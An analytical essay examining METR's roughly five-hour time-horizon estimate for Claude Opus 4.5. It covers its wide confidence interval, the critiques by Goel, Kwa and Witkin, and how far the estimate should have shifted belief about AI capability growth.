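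The upper end of Opus 4.5's actual interval was 11 times the lower end, close to the ratio of 9.5 in the calculation. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's actual interval, the ratio was less than five. The shallow slope thus accounts for most of the difference in width between the two models. The calculation is approximate because it holds the slope fixed, while METR's program fits a new one in every round. It also puts the two ends of the interval the same factor above and below the estimate, so it cannot explain why Opus 4.5's interval extended so much further upward.

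### Almost nothing beyond the ceiling

The tasks shorter than Opus 4.5's horizon limited how far the estimate could fall. For the horizon to drop below an hour, the model would have to fail about half of the tasks of that length. The suite had dozens of tasks under an hour and the model could do most of them, so even an unlucky draw included many of those successes.

The data limited the upper end of the interval much less than the lower end. The suite had at most seven tasks longer than 16 hours, and Opus 4.5's failures on them helped pull the curve down at long task lengths. In rounds where the program drew few of these tasks, or drew several copies of the eight-hour tasks that the model had solved, the curve stayed high and crossed 50% at a length where the suite had almost no tasks, so the horizon was mostly an extrapolation.

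This problem was less severe for earlier models, as their intervals show. The table uses the figures METR first announced for the last two models and its January 2026 list for the others.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Lower end: estimate divided by | Upper end: estimate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2.0 | 1.8 |
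| Grok 4 | 1 h 49 min | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 h 2 min | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |

For models with horizons of about an hour and a half or less, the upper side of the interval was shorter than the lower side. The suite had plenty of longer tasks that those models mostly failed, which kept the curve from crossing 50% much later. The two sides were roughly equal for horizons of around two hours. In METR's January figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper side was a little longer, with the upper bound at 2.4 times the estimate and the estimate at 2.1 times the lower bound. Opus 4.5's horizon was closer to the suite's ceiling and its curve was shallower, so the upper side became much longer.

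METR's next task set supports this explanation. It included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

### Can such wide intervals separate two models?

In April 2026, critics of METR's chart complained that its intervals were too wide to distinguish obviously different models. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlapped, even though programmers found the newer model far more capable. The critics also objected that the chart cut off the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a successor to Opus 4.5, which hid how lopsided the interval was. They asked for many more long tasks, from 16 hours to five days.

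A METR researcher agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a real problem, but said that such tasks are hard to make and that money alone would not fix the shortage. Another had pointed out that even the incomplete human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years.

The first researcher disputed the claim about telling models apart, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. In the worked example, leaving out the graphics task would lower the horizon of every AI that can do it, so their order could stay the same. The researcher thought METR should find a better way to present this uncertainty.

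Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ, even when the errors are independent, because two estimates are unlikely to both be off by the full width of their intervals in opposite directions. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, the intervals overlap until one estimate is four times the other, but the difference is statistically significant once the ratio reaches 2^√2, or about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 18 minutes and GPT-4's a little over five, a ratio of 3.4, so METR's measurements do distinguish the two models in the critics' example.

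Shared errors make comparisons between models more precise, but how much more depends on how similar the models are. Kwa and colleagues measured this similarity by checking whether models tend to succeed on the same tasks. The correlation between two models' success rates averaged 0.71, but much of that arises because all models succeed less often on long tasks. After they adjusted for task length and each model's ability, the correlation was 0.38.

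If errors in the horizons have the same correlation of 0.38, the ratio needed for a significant difference falls from 2.7 to about 2.2. With a correlation of 0.71, it would fall to 1.7. The lower correlation fits a METR author's January comment that error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

Opus 4.5's horizon was 1.8 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its own confidence interval spanned more than a factor of two. If the two models' errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, another draw of tasks would still put Opus 4.5 ahead roughly 82% of the time with independent errors, 87% with a correlation of 0.38, and 95% with a correlation of 0.71. Opus 4.5 was probably the better model on this kind of task, but the evidence was weaker than the gap between two and a half hours and nearly five suggests.

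The correlation for this pair could also be lower than average, because OpenAI's models mostly did not share Opus 4.5's dip on tasks of two to four hours, many of which are cybersecurity contests. Adding more cybersecurity tasks might therefore lower Opus 4.5's horizon but not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

METR's published intervals cannot show how large Opus 4.5's lead was likely to be, because METR's program runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A direct comparison would use the same redrawn tasks for both models in each round and record the ratio of their horizons. The middle 95% of those ratios would give a likely range for the lead.

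## How the estimate was received, December 2025 to February 2026

METR gave the wide interval in its announcement and questioned the upper end, but most of the first reactions were to the central figure. Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* reproduces posts by two popular AI safety researchers who, in Goel's words, were making "massive updates" because of the result. The posts drew more than 200 likes within six hours. Goel complained that AI safety researchers were basing their timelines (forecasts of when AI will match or overtake people) and research priorities on METR's chart. Goel also suspected that the chart had influenced large investments, but had only anecdotal evidence.

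On the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had bet Daniel Kokotajlo that time horizons would plateau before eight hours wrote that they would probably lose. Opus 4.5's estimate of 289 minutes was about three quarters of a doubling short of eight hours. Horizons would reach eight hours in about three months at the fast rate of 2025 (one doubling every 122 days) and in about five at the slow rate (one every 196 days). Starting from the lower end of the interval, they would need nine to 14 months. The upper end was already above eight hours, so if it was correct, the commenter had lost the bet.

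Some early readers misunderstood the number. In a Hacker News discussion of METR's result, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had not really understood long tasks until he had an AI agent translate software from Python to JavaScript and watched it work for more than four hours. Another user pointed out that METR's hours measure how long the task takes a person. One AI newsletter writer reported that METR thought the true horizon was longer than its estimate because the suite had too few long tasks. METR had actually thought that the upper end of the interval was too high.

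The press was more careful. On 21 December, The Decoder put "nearly five hours" in its headline, but the article also gave the 27-minute 80% time horizon, described the 20-hour upper limit as probable noise, and linked to Goel's critique.

People often repeated the estimate without its confidence interval. On 3 January 2026, David Rein, who co-wrote the original METR paper, explained the method in episode 47 of the podcast *AXRP*. The episode's written introduction gives Opus 4.5's horizon as "4 hours and 50 minutes" with no range. Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and later recalled in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the record when she made them was "about five hours".

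### Fourteen tasks with public topics

Goel's critique appeared within a day of the estimate and became the most cited. It raises two objections to the data behind the 2025 estimates and one to the method.

The first objection was that METR had too few tasks. During 2025, the frontier moved from a horizon of about one hour to more than four, but only 14 tasks in METR's suite took between one and four hours. (Another 14 took eight hours or more.) Goel argued that nobody should draw conclusions from the 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range about when human-level AI will arrive, whether China is catching up with the United States, or how far open models trail closed ones.

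Goel's second objection is that anyone can find out what the tasks are about. METR had published a description of every HCAST task, sorted by length. Most of the tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering problems. A company that wanted a longer horizon for its model could generate practice problems like these, or pay a data vendor to write them, and train on the results. With so few tasks in that range, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

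Goel did not accuse any company of doing this on purpose. AI companies have their own reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI had said openly that it was targeting these skills in its Codex models. Goel doubted that the gains would carry over to other kinds of work, because METR was testing the skills that the companies were trying hardest to improve.

This second objection does not fit Opus 4.5 well. The model did poorly on tasks of two to four hours, where the cybersecurity contests are concentrated, and its record estimate came from its results on longer tasks. A commenter on LessWrong made the same point to Goel. Goel's essay also says that a model could get a high estimate by solving some of the eight-hour RE-Bench problems through luck or overfitting, and gives Opus 4.5 as the example. The shortage of tasks is therefore a good reason to distrust the five-hour figure, although most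 of the tasks that affected it most were longer than the 14 that Goel counted.

### Does overall accuracy give the same trend?

Goel's third objection applies to every time horizon METR has published. Goel recalculated the horizons using only each model's overall accuracy and the task lengths, with the slope fixed at 0.7 for all models. This produced much the same exponential trend as METR's, even though it ignored which tasks each model had solved.

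This works because, when the slope of the success curve is fixed, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the curve predicts as many successes as the model had, after weighting. Two models with the same weighted total of successes therefore get the same horizon, even if one solved the short tasks and the other the long ones. METR also fits the slope, so its estimate depends somewhat on which tasks a model solves.

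A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* suggested an even simpler calculation. If task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, one could skip the curve and look up the task length at the percentile that matches the model's accuracy. With a as the shortest task length, b as the longest and A as the accuracy, this gives

ln h = ln a + A × ln(b/a)

METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, so ln(b/a) is about 11.6. Each percentage point of accuracy then multiplies the horizon by e^0.116, or 1.12, and six points double it. Another commenter gave overall accuracies for three models, which allow a check:

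| Model | Overall accuracy | Horizon relative to o3, from accuracy alone | Horizon relative to o3, as METR measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The formula puts all three horizons too low (about 100 minutes for Opus 4.5) because the real task lengths are not evenly spread, but it gets the ratios nearly right. Opus 4.5's large lead over GPT-5 on METR's chart corresponds to five percentage points of accuracy. The commenter who supplied the accuracies said that if METR had plotted accuracy instead, a sceptic could have said that a year of rapidly growing investment had added another 10%. The commenter also doubted that Opus 4.5 was really twice as good at software engineering as Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released a few months before.

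One of the METR paper's authors replied that a model with twice the horizon need not feel twice as good. The user has to step in half as often, but each time has about twice as much code to understand and more complicated failures to deal with. On tasks much longer than the horizon, which most tasks still are, the author would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made people only about 1.2 times faster.

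Goel concluded that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the choice of curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, tested this by instead fitting a straight line against the logarithm of task length. The trend was still exponential, although some fits were bad and the error bars became huge. The employee attributed the trend to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rose at a roughly steady rate. With tasks spread this way, steady gains in accuracy become exponential gains in task length, whichever curve METR uses.

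Under that explanation, Goel's arithmetic is correct but the conclusion does not follow. The trend could still have failed because, as another commenter put it, everything depends on when a model solves the next task. If each doubling of the time horizon takes six points of accuracy, doubling every six or seven months requires a gain of about one point a month, which METR's method does not guarantee. Goel came to think that the choice of curve probably did not matter, and guessed that the trend would have broken if accuracy had stayed flat for months.

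Goel had also doubted that task length predicts success at all without the SWAA tasks, which take seconds. A commenter reran METR's analysis without them and found that the success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points on the full set. Task length explained 51% of the variation in success rates, down from 83%. One of the people behind SWAA replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers that percentage. For example, if every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the variation, however strong the real relationship. The nearly unchanged slope supports that reply, but about half of the variation among tasks longer than a minute still comes from something other than length.

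The dispute most relevant to Opus 4.5 was about the long-run trend. One commenter argued that confidence in exponential growth rests on six years of models and similar trends in other datasets, not on a handful of tasks. Another answered that the AI industry had changed so much in the past couple of years that the six-year trend was a poor guide to the future. People needed a good measure of the recent trend, and for that METR had only the 14 tasks. Both points hold, because the older models make it hard to deny that horizons have grown exponentially but cannot show whether growth sped up in 2025, as people were concluding from Opus 4.5.

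### Thomas Kwa's note

One of the METR paper's authors commented on Goel's essay, disagreeing with some of its claims but ranking the limited number and variety of tasks among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. The commenter promised a post on the subject. Thomas Kwa, a lead author, posted a list of such reasons on LessWrong, and METR published an edited version on its website on 22 January 2026.

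Kwa wrote in the note that Claude's "true" horizon could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. Those figures are 0.9 of a doubling apart, or about six months of progress at the long-run rate. Both are far inside the 95% interval, so Kwa was describing ordinary uncertainty rather than the extremes.

Most of the note is about the method, and some of its warnings are new. Kwa could not explain why OpenAI had found no relationship between price and success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, so a method based on task length should work there too. He also acknowledged a possible selection bias, because METR mostly builds tasks that current models cannot do but that models might manage within a year or two. AI companies can also train models on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would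 have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which Kwa called hard.

Kwa was equally doubtful about measuring very high reliability. To measure a 99% time horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, but its suite had six between two and four hours. Fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to contain mistakes. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

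He still defended the long-run growth rate of one doubling every six to seven months, and the extrapolation that the horizon will reach one working month around 2030. He considered these the most important results, rather than any particular model's exact horizon. He argued that even systematic errors in the task lengths would not change the growth rate much, because the lengths span a factor of about 10,000. A rough calculation supports this. If the shortest tasks had the right lengths and the longest were half as long as METR believed, with the error growing steadily in between, the doubling time would be only 8% longer.

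Kwa made an exception for recent growth, crediting the point to his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks had no human baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress had accelerated in 2025. The horizon doubled about every 115 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February (56 minutes) and Opus 4.5 in November (289 minutes). If METR's time estimates were right for one-hour tasks but its five-hour tasks really took two and a half hours, the doubling time over those nine months would be about 200 days, and the apparent acceleration would disappear.

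Kwa also warned against using time horizons to date the arrival of much more capable AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect growth to become faster than exponential, and their model depends heavily on one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing it can move the predicted date of the first AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa said there was little data to set it. One of the forecasters basically agreed and wished for a better way to ground such forecasts. In another comment, the group suggested tracking how much AI speeds up programmers, which it said would probably make time horizons obsolete, but it lacked the capacity to do this itself.

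### A wholesale rejection of the graph

Goel and Kwa both thought time horizons were worth measuring, but Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer in January 2026, that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about how soon AI might replace knowledge workers. He concluded that nobody could fix the chart and that readers should look for better information elsewhere. Only one passage of his article deals with Opus 4.5. In it, he accepted that the model might sometimes complete a task that takes METR's baseliners five hours, but said that if an engineer with more relevant experience needs only one hour, the five-hour figure is misleading about how well the model could replace that engineer.

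Witkin's evidence is METR's own comparison, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a repository's maintainers. The comparison covers too few issues to give a correction factor for the whole suite, but it does support his narrower point.

Witkin's other objections concern the method:

- **Realism.** No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. METR made that comparison in March 2025, eight months before Opus 4.5 came out, so it cannot show how the newer model would do.
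- **Leaked answers.** METR acknowledges that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin was able to identify 35 of the 46 task families in the time-horizon suite. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Models may therefore have seen some of the answers during training.
- **The baseliners.** METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful attempts per task. Witkin considers that far too small and unrepresentative a sample to stand for "humans".
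- **Pay.** The baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so Witkin argues that they had a reason to work slowly, which would make the tasks look longer than they are.

The argument about pay is weaker than it looks. According to Witkin, the fastest successful baseliner on a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the group's average time, or five hours' pay on a task that averaged five hours. On such a task, spending an extra hour to earn one more hour's pay was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of winning the bonus by less than 20 percentage points and the baseliner had no other paid task to move on to. Someone with no hope of being fastest could still gain by going slowly, but METR's researchers had reported the opposite problem, with baseliners giving up too early.

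Witkin also disputed the most common defense of the chart, that errors in the task lengths shift every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. He argued that the errors are unlikely to be uniform, because experts can hardly be much faster than other engineers on very short tasks but may be much faster on long ones. If so, METR has overstated the lengths of long tasks more than those of short ones, and the true doubling time is longer than it reports.

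That argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect on the long-run trend is moderate. Suppose experts are no faster on the shortest tasks and five times faster on the longest, with the gap again growing steadily over a 10,000-fold range of task lengths. The doubling time then rises from 196 days to about 238. Growth would be slow only if the errors were much larger, or fell mostly on the long tasks that matter for recent models, which is Cunningham's worry.

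Another piece of Witkin's evidence, however, implies a shorter doubling time. He cites METR's observation that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Fixed overhead like this inflates short tasks proportionally more than long ones, so removing it would widen the range of task lengths and shorten the doubling time.

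Witkin also objected, correctly, that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times. He expected that uncertainty to be enormous but did not estimate it.

In the comments at Transformer, a reader objected that the chart clearly contains some signal, so it should change one's mind at least a little. Witkin answered that it should not change one's mind at all, though he allowed that it is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, which he thought nobody still doubted. The same reader pointed to METR's study of other fields, where horizons had also grown exponentially. Witkin replied that those benchmarks share many of the same flaws, since annotators guessed many of the task lengths and AI companies train hard for all of the tests. The reader also asked Witkin to turn his claims into predictions that METR or someone else could check, such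 as how long a differently paid group of baseliners would take. Witkin said he would consider it but was busy.

### "The most misunderstood graph in AI"

On 5 February 2026, MIT Technology Review published Grace Huckins's article "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph" in many ways. Like Kwa two weeks earlier, she was objecting to how people used the chart as a whole, and she did not retract the Opus 4.5 estimate or any other.

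In March, Derek Thompson repeated Von Arx's remark in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) and added that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. The first myth he set out to correct was that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. METR had a new record by then, and Thompson wrote in his opening summary that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours. He did not mention the 50% success rate or the confidence interval in that summary.

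## How far the estimate should have moved belief about the trend

The December estimate was evidence about both how capable Opus 4.5 was and how fast the frontier was moving. Given what people knew at the time, a good estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was a little under four hours, rather than nearly five. Someone who had thought fast and slow growth equally likely should have raised their probability of fast growth to between 54% and 65%.

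METR published neither answer. Both are original calculations from METR's horizons and intervals, and they depend on assumptions that a reader could reasonably change.

### Combining the estimate with an expectation

A sensible way to treat a noisy measurement is to average it with the value expected beforehand, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

Before the announcement, the slow trend from GPT-5 put a late-November frontier model at about 200 minutes, but that figure was uncertain. A forecast from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave less than 170 minutes, and the fast trend from GPT-5 gave 255. Suppose the expectation was centered on 200 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. There was then roughly a two-in-three chance that the true horizon lay between 134 and 298 minutes, a range that covers all three forecasts.

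METR's measurement was less certain than this. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations. With the 110 to 1,268 minutes that METR gave in January for the same estimate, the standard deviation is

ln(1268/110) / 3.92 = 0.62

The weight on the measurement is then

w = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.62²) = 0.29

and the combined estimate is

ln h = 0.29 × ln 289 + 0.71 × ln 200

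which gives about 223 minutes, or 3 hours 43 minutes. The 95% range around it runs from just under two hours to a little over seven.

The result depends on how confident one was in the trend:

| Standard deviation of the expectation | Two-in-three range beforehand | Weight on METR's measurement | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 164 to 244 min | 9% | 207 min |
| 0.4 | 134 to 298 min | 29% | 223 min |
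| 0.6 | 110 to 364 min | 48% | 239 min |
| 1.0 | 74 to 544 min | 72% | 261 min |

Even someone with only a vague idea of what to expect (the last row) should have ended up about half an hour below the headline figure. Where the expectation is centered matters more than how wide it is. Someone who believed in the fast trend, expecting 255 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.4, would have ended up at about 265 minutes, 42 more than someone who believed in the slow trend and saw the same measurement.

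The calculation treats the expectation and the measurement as independent, but the expectation starts from GPT-5's estimated horizon, which shares much of its error with the estimate for Opus 4.5. METR's measurement is therefore better evidence of how far Opus 4.5 was ahead of GPT-5 than of its absolute horizon. If the error in that comparison was only 0.3, the weight on the measurement rises to 64% and the combined estimate to 253 minutes. The combined estimate still contains whatever error the two models' estimates share.

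### Why record readings tend to be too high

METR announced the estimate as its highest so far, which was itself a reason to suspect it was too high. Each estimate reflects both a model's ability and some luck, and the highest of several tends to have benefited from good luck, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring how much time AI saves, simulates 200 tasks, on each of which an AI has exactly an 80% chance of success. The AI attempts each task ten times, and a task counts as reliable if at least nine attempts succeed. By luck, 37.5% of the tasks pass. The AI succeeds in 92.9% of its attempts at those tasks, but it is no better at them than at the others, and its success rate would fall back to 80% in new attempts.

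METR encountered a more extreme case of the same bias in November. To see how long a horizon its suite could measure, it imagined a composite AI that did as well on each task as the best of the AIs tested. This composite had a horizon of about ten hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for the best real model. METR warned that the figure was far too high because the composite received the result of whichever AI had been luckiest on each task. Some of the gap is real, since different AIs are good at different things, but METR did not think anyone could build an AI that performed nearly as well with only one attempt per task.

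The bias is worse for imprecise estimates. Suppose GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 had the same true horizon, and their estimates had independent errors with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.62 in the logarithm of the horizon. Each model would come out ahead half the time. When it did, its estimate would be too high by an average of 18% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 52% for Opus 4.5 (averaging the logarithms). The two models may not have been equally capable, but a record with an unusually wide interval deserves more suspicion than one with a narrow interval.

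The combined estimate of 223 minutes already allows for this, because it moves any reading above the expectation back toward it. Discounting that estimate again because the reading set a record would correct for the same thing twice.

Trend lines have the same problem. By default, METR and Epoch AI fit them only through models that beat every earlier release, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains. If luck inflates every record by the same factor, the estimated growth rate is still correct. But METR's estimates became noisier as models approached the limit of what its task suite could measure. Luck therefore probably inflated the latest record more than the older ones, making recent growth look faster than it was.

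### Did other benchmarks show the same jump?

One commenter on LessWrong tested the estimate against other measures of Opus 4.5. The method had three steps:

1. Measure how fast Anthropic's Sonnet models improved between Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September.
2. Assume that the Opus models improved at the same pace, starting from Opus 4, which also came out in May.
3. Work out when that pace would have reached Opus 4.5's actual score, and compare the date with its release in November.

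| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the expected date |
|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4.5 months ahead |
| Overall accuracy on METR's tasks | 2.4 months ahead |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench with a simple command-line agent (fixing real software bugs) | about a week behind |
| METR's 80% time horizon | about a month behind |

METR's estimate of about five hours for the 50% time horizon is well above what one commenter's overall view implied. The commenter's best guess was that Opus 4.5 was about one month ahead of the trend, which implied a 50% horizon of roughly 190 to 210 minutes.

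The commenter did the modeling with GPT-5.2 and could not share the session, but anyone can repeat the main calculation. METR's horizon for Sonnet rose from 75 to 122 minutes in 130 days, which is a doubling every 185 days. At that pace, Opus would have gone from 86 minutes in May to about 172 in late November, and would not have reached METR's estimate of 289 until April 2026. If Opus had been one month ahead of that pace, its horizon in late November would have been 193 minutes. The scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Opus 4.5 about 1.0 month ahead on the index, close to the commenter's 1.3.

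METR's estimate of 289 minutes would also not have been very surprising if the true horizon were near 200 minutes. With a standard deviation of 0.62, a model with a true horizon of 200 minutes would get an estimate of 289 or more about 28% of the time.

Of the five measures, only Epoch's index and SWE-bench are independent of METR's data. The other three come from the same runs on METR's tasks, and the 80% horizon falls almost automatically when the success curve flattens.

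The assumption that Sonnet and Opus improved at the same pace has mixed support. On METR's tasks, Opus's time horizon rose from 86 minutes in May to 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 in August, a rate that would double it every 184 days and almost exactly matches Sonnet's. But on Epoch's index, Opus improved at only about a third of Sonnet's daily rate, gaining 0.8 points over the same months.

Small differences between uncertain scores also make the measured pace unstable. Sonnet gained 4.1 points on Epoch's index, and each of the two scores has a 95% interval more than five points wide. Opus 4.5 would have been 3.3 months ahead if Sonnet had gained one point less, and slightly behind if Sonnet had gained one point more.

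The time-horizon calculation is no more reliable, since changing one estimate removes most of the anomaly. When METR reran the old tasks in January, it measured Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 164 minutes instead of 122. With that figure, the commenter's method gives Sonnet a doubling time of 115 days. The expected horizon for Opus 4.5 rises to about 263 minutes, and its lead over expectation shrinks from 4.5 months to half a month. This may overcorrect, because METR did not rerun Sonnet 4 and the new software may have helped Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had the rerun results in December, either.

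The benchmarks might also disagree because they measure different abilities. Most tests in a broad index do not involve hours of work, so an AI that had improved mainly at long tasks should gain more on METR's measure than on the index. In the version of the index used for the scores above, Opus 4.5 has 149.9 points and GPT-5 has 150.0, even though METR's horizon for GPT-5 was less than half as long. Either METR's test overstated Opus 4.5's ability, or it measured a strength that the index mostly leaves out.

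A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* used METR's bar charts for each range of task lengths to judge Opus 4.5's strength. Relative to the pace of progress between Sonnet models, Opus 4.5 was about a month ahead on tasks of two to four hours, on schedule for four to eight hours, and about three months ahead for eight to 16. The commenter concluded that the model was one or two months ahead overall and that much of the remaining jump came from fitting the curve. This is weak evidence because each range contains so few tasks, but it agrees with the other comparisons that 289 minutes was probably somewhat too high.

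### How fast the frontier was moving

Two hypotheses about the trend are that horizons were doubling every 122 days or every 196 days. The estimate should multiply the odds of the first against the second by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the estimate under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Starting from GPT-5, the fast rate predicted 255 minutes and the slow rate about 201. On a logarithmic scale, the measured 289 minutes was 0.13 above the fast prediction and 0.36 above the slow one. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the likelihood ratio is

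exp((0.36² − 0.13²) / (2s²))

With s = 0.62, the likelihood ratio is 1.16, so someone who gave the fast rate a 50% probability beforehand should have raised it to 54%.

That takes GPT-5's own horizon as exact. Its interval implies a standard deviation of 0.36, and if its error was independent of the error for Opus 4.5, the two add up to an error of 0.72 in the comparison. The errors are correlated, however, so part of them cancels:

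| Assumption about the errors | Error in the comparison | Likelihood ratio | Fast rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.72 | 1.12 | 53% |
| GPT-5's horizon exact | 0.62 | 1.16 | 54% |
| Correlation of 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 54% |
| Correlation of 0.71 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 57% |
| Nearly all error shared | 0.30 | 1.9 | 65% |

The correlations of 0.38 and 0.71 are the adjusted and unadjusted figures from Kwa and colleagues. An error of 0.3 would require a correlation of about 0.95, so 65% is close to the highest probability that this one estimate could justify for someone who started at even odds. The table also assumes that every frontier model lands exactly on its trend. If models scatter around the trend, each ratio moves closer to 1.

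A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* was dismayed that people were making dramatic updates from what should usually be "1-few bits of surprisal". One bit changes the odds by a factor of two. By the calculation above, the Opus 4.5 estimate provided between 0.2 and 0.9 bits of evidence about growth.

The evidence is weak because the two rates' predictions had little time to diverge. After 109 days, they differ by a factor of only 1.26, much less than the uncertainty in the reading. For a single reading to favor the correct rate by ten to one in a typical case, the predictions would need to diverge for about 300 days if the error is 0.3, and about 620 days if it is 0.62. If the comparison starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out days before Opus 4.5, both rates predict almost the same horizon and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The gap between those two models is therefore almost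 no evidence of how fast the frontier was growing, though it could show that one model was better than the other.

The change in belief looks just as modest when expressed in dates. Extrapolating from GPT-5, an AI would reach a horizon of one working month around September 2027 at the fast rate and December 2028 at the slow one. For someone who starts with even odds on the two rates, raising the probability of the fast rate to 54% brings the average date forward by about two and a half weeks, and raising it to 65% brings it forward by ten weeks.

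### How one point changed the charts

People who looked at METR's chart in December saw something more dramatic, because a new point at the end of a short series can shift a fitted line substantially.

A least-squares line through the logarithms of the five earlier 2025 time-horizon estimates for frontier models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a doubling time of 177 days. Adding the single estimate for Opus 4.5 shortens the doubling time to 146 days and raises the implied growth from 4.2-fold to 5.7-fold a year.

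| Readings in the fit | Doubling time without Opus 4.5 | Doubling time with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 frontier, METR's January list for the old tasks | 177 days | 146 days |
| 2025 frontier, figures METR first announced | 188 days | 150 days |
| 2025 frontier, January list, precise readings weighted more | 170 days | 155 days |
| 12 records from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 | 194 days | 190 days |

The first two rows treat Opus 4.5 as if METR had measured it as precisely as the others. The third row weights each reading by the inverse square of its standard deviation, so Opus 4.5, with its wide interval, counts for less, and the change in the doubling time shrinks by half.

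The last row is a rough fit to the five earlier 2025 readings plus those of GPT-2, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its doubling time is close to METR's own 196 days. A reading that is off by a factor of 1.5 at one end hardly changes the slope of this line, because the horizon grew several thousandfold over nearly seven years. The same error changes the slope a great deal over nine months, when the horizon grew only about threefold before Opus 4.5.

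The interval for Opus 4.5 shows how weak the short fit is. If the other five readings stay fixed and Opus 4.5 is at the lower end of its interval, the doubling time is 247 days, longer than in the long-run trend. If Opus 4.5 is at the upper end, the doubling time is 90 days.

The five earlier readings also left the rate uncertain. Even if we treat them as exact, a line fitted to only five points gives a 95% confidence interval of 111 to 427 days for the doubling time. The estimate fell from 177 to 146 days, and both values are well within that interval.

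How much growth appears to have changed also depends on the starting year. On its old task set, with Opus 4.5 included, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 165 days for models released since the start of 2023, and 109 days for models released since the start of 2024.

### The case for a larger update

Even odds may have been the wrong starting point, because by December 2025 several earlier estimates already pointed to growth faster than the long-run trend. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, written before the Opus 4.5 estimate, noted that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their time horizon one to three months earlier than the predicted curve implied.

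Evidence also came from outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It dated the change to April 2024 and found a smaller, 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons starting in October 2024. Epoch noted that both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

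Someone who found this convincing might have put the odds at three to one in favor of the fast rate before seeing the estimate for Opus 4.5. The estimate would have raised their confidence from 75% to between 78% and 85%. Such a strong belief in faster growth is defensible, but most of it was justified before METR measured Opus 4.5.

However, the 122-day rate was fitted to recent models' time-horizon estimates, so treating those estimates as new confirmation of the rate would count the same evidence twice. The estimates also rely on the same METR tasks, so Tom Cunningham's worry that the lengths of the longer tasks may be misjudged applies to all of them.

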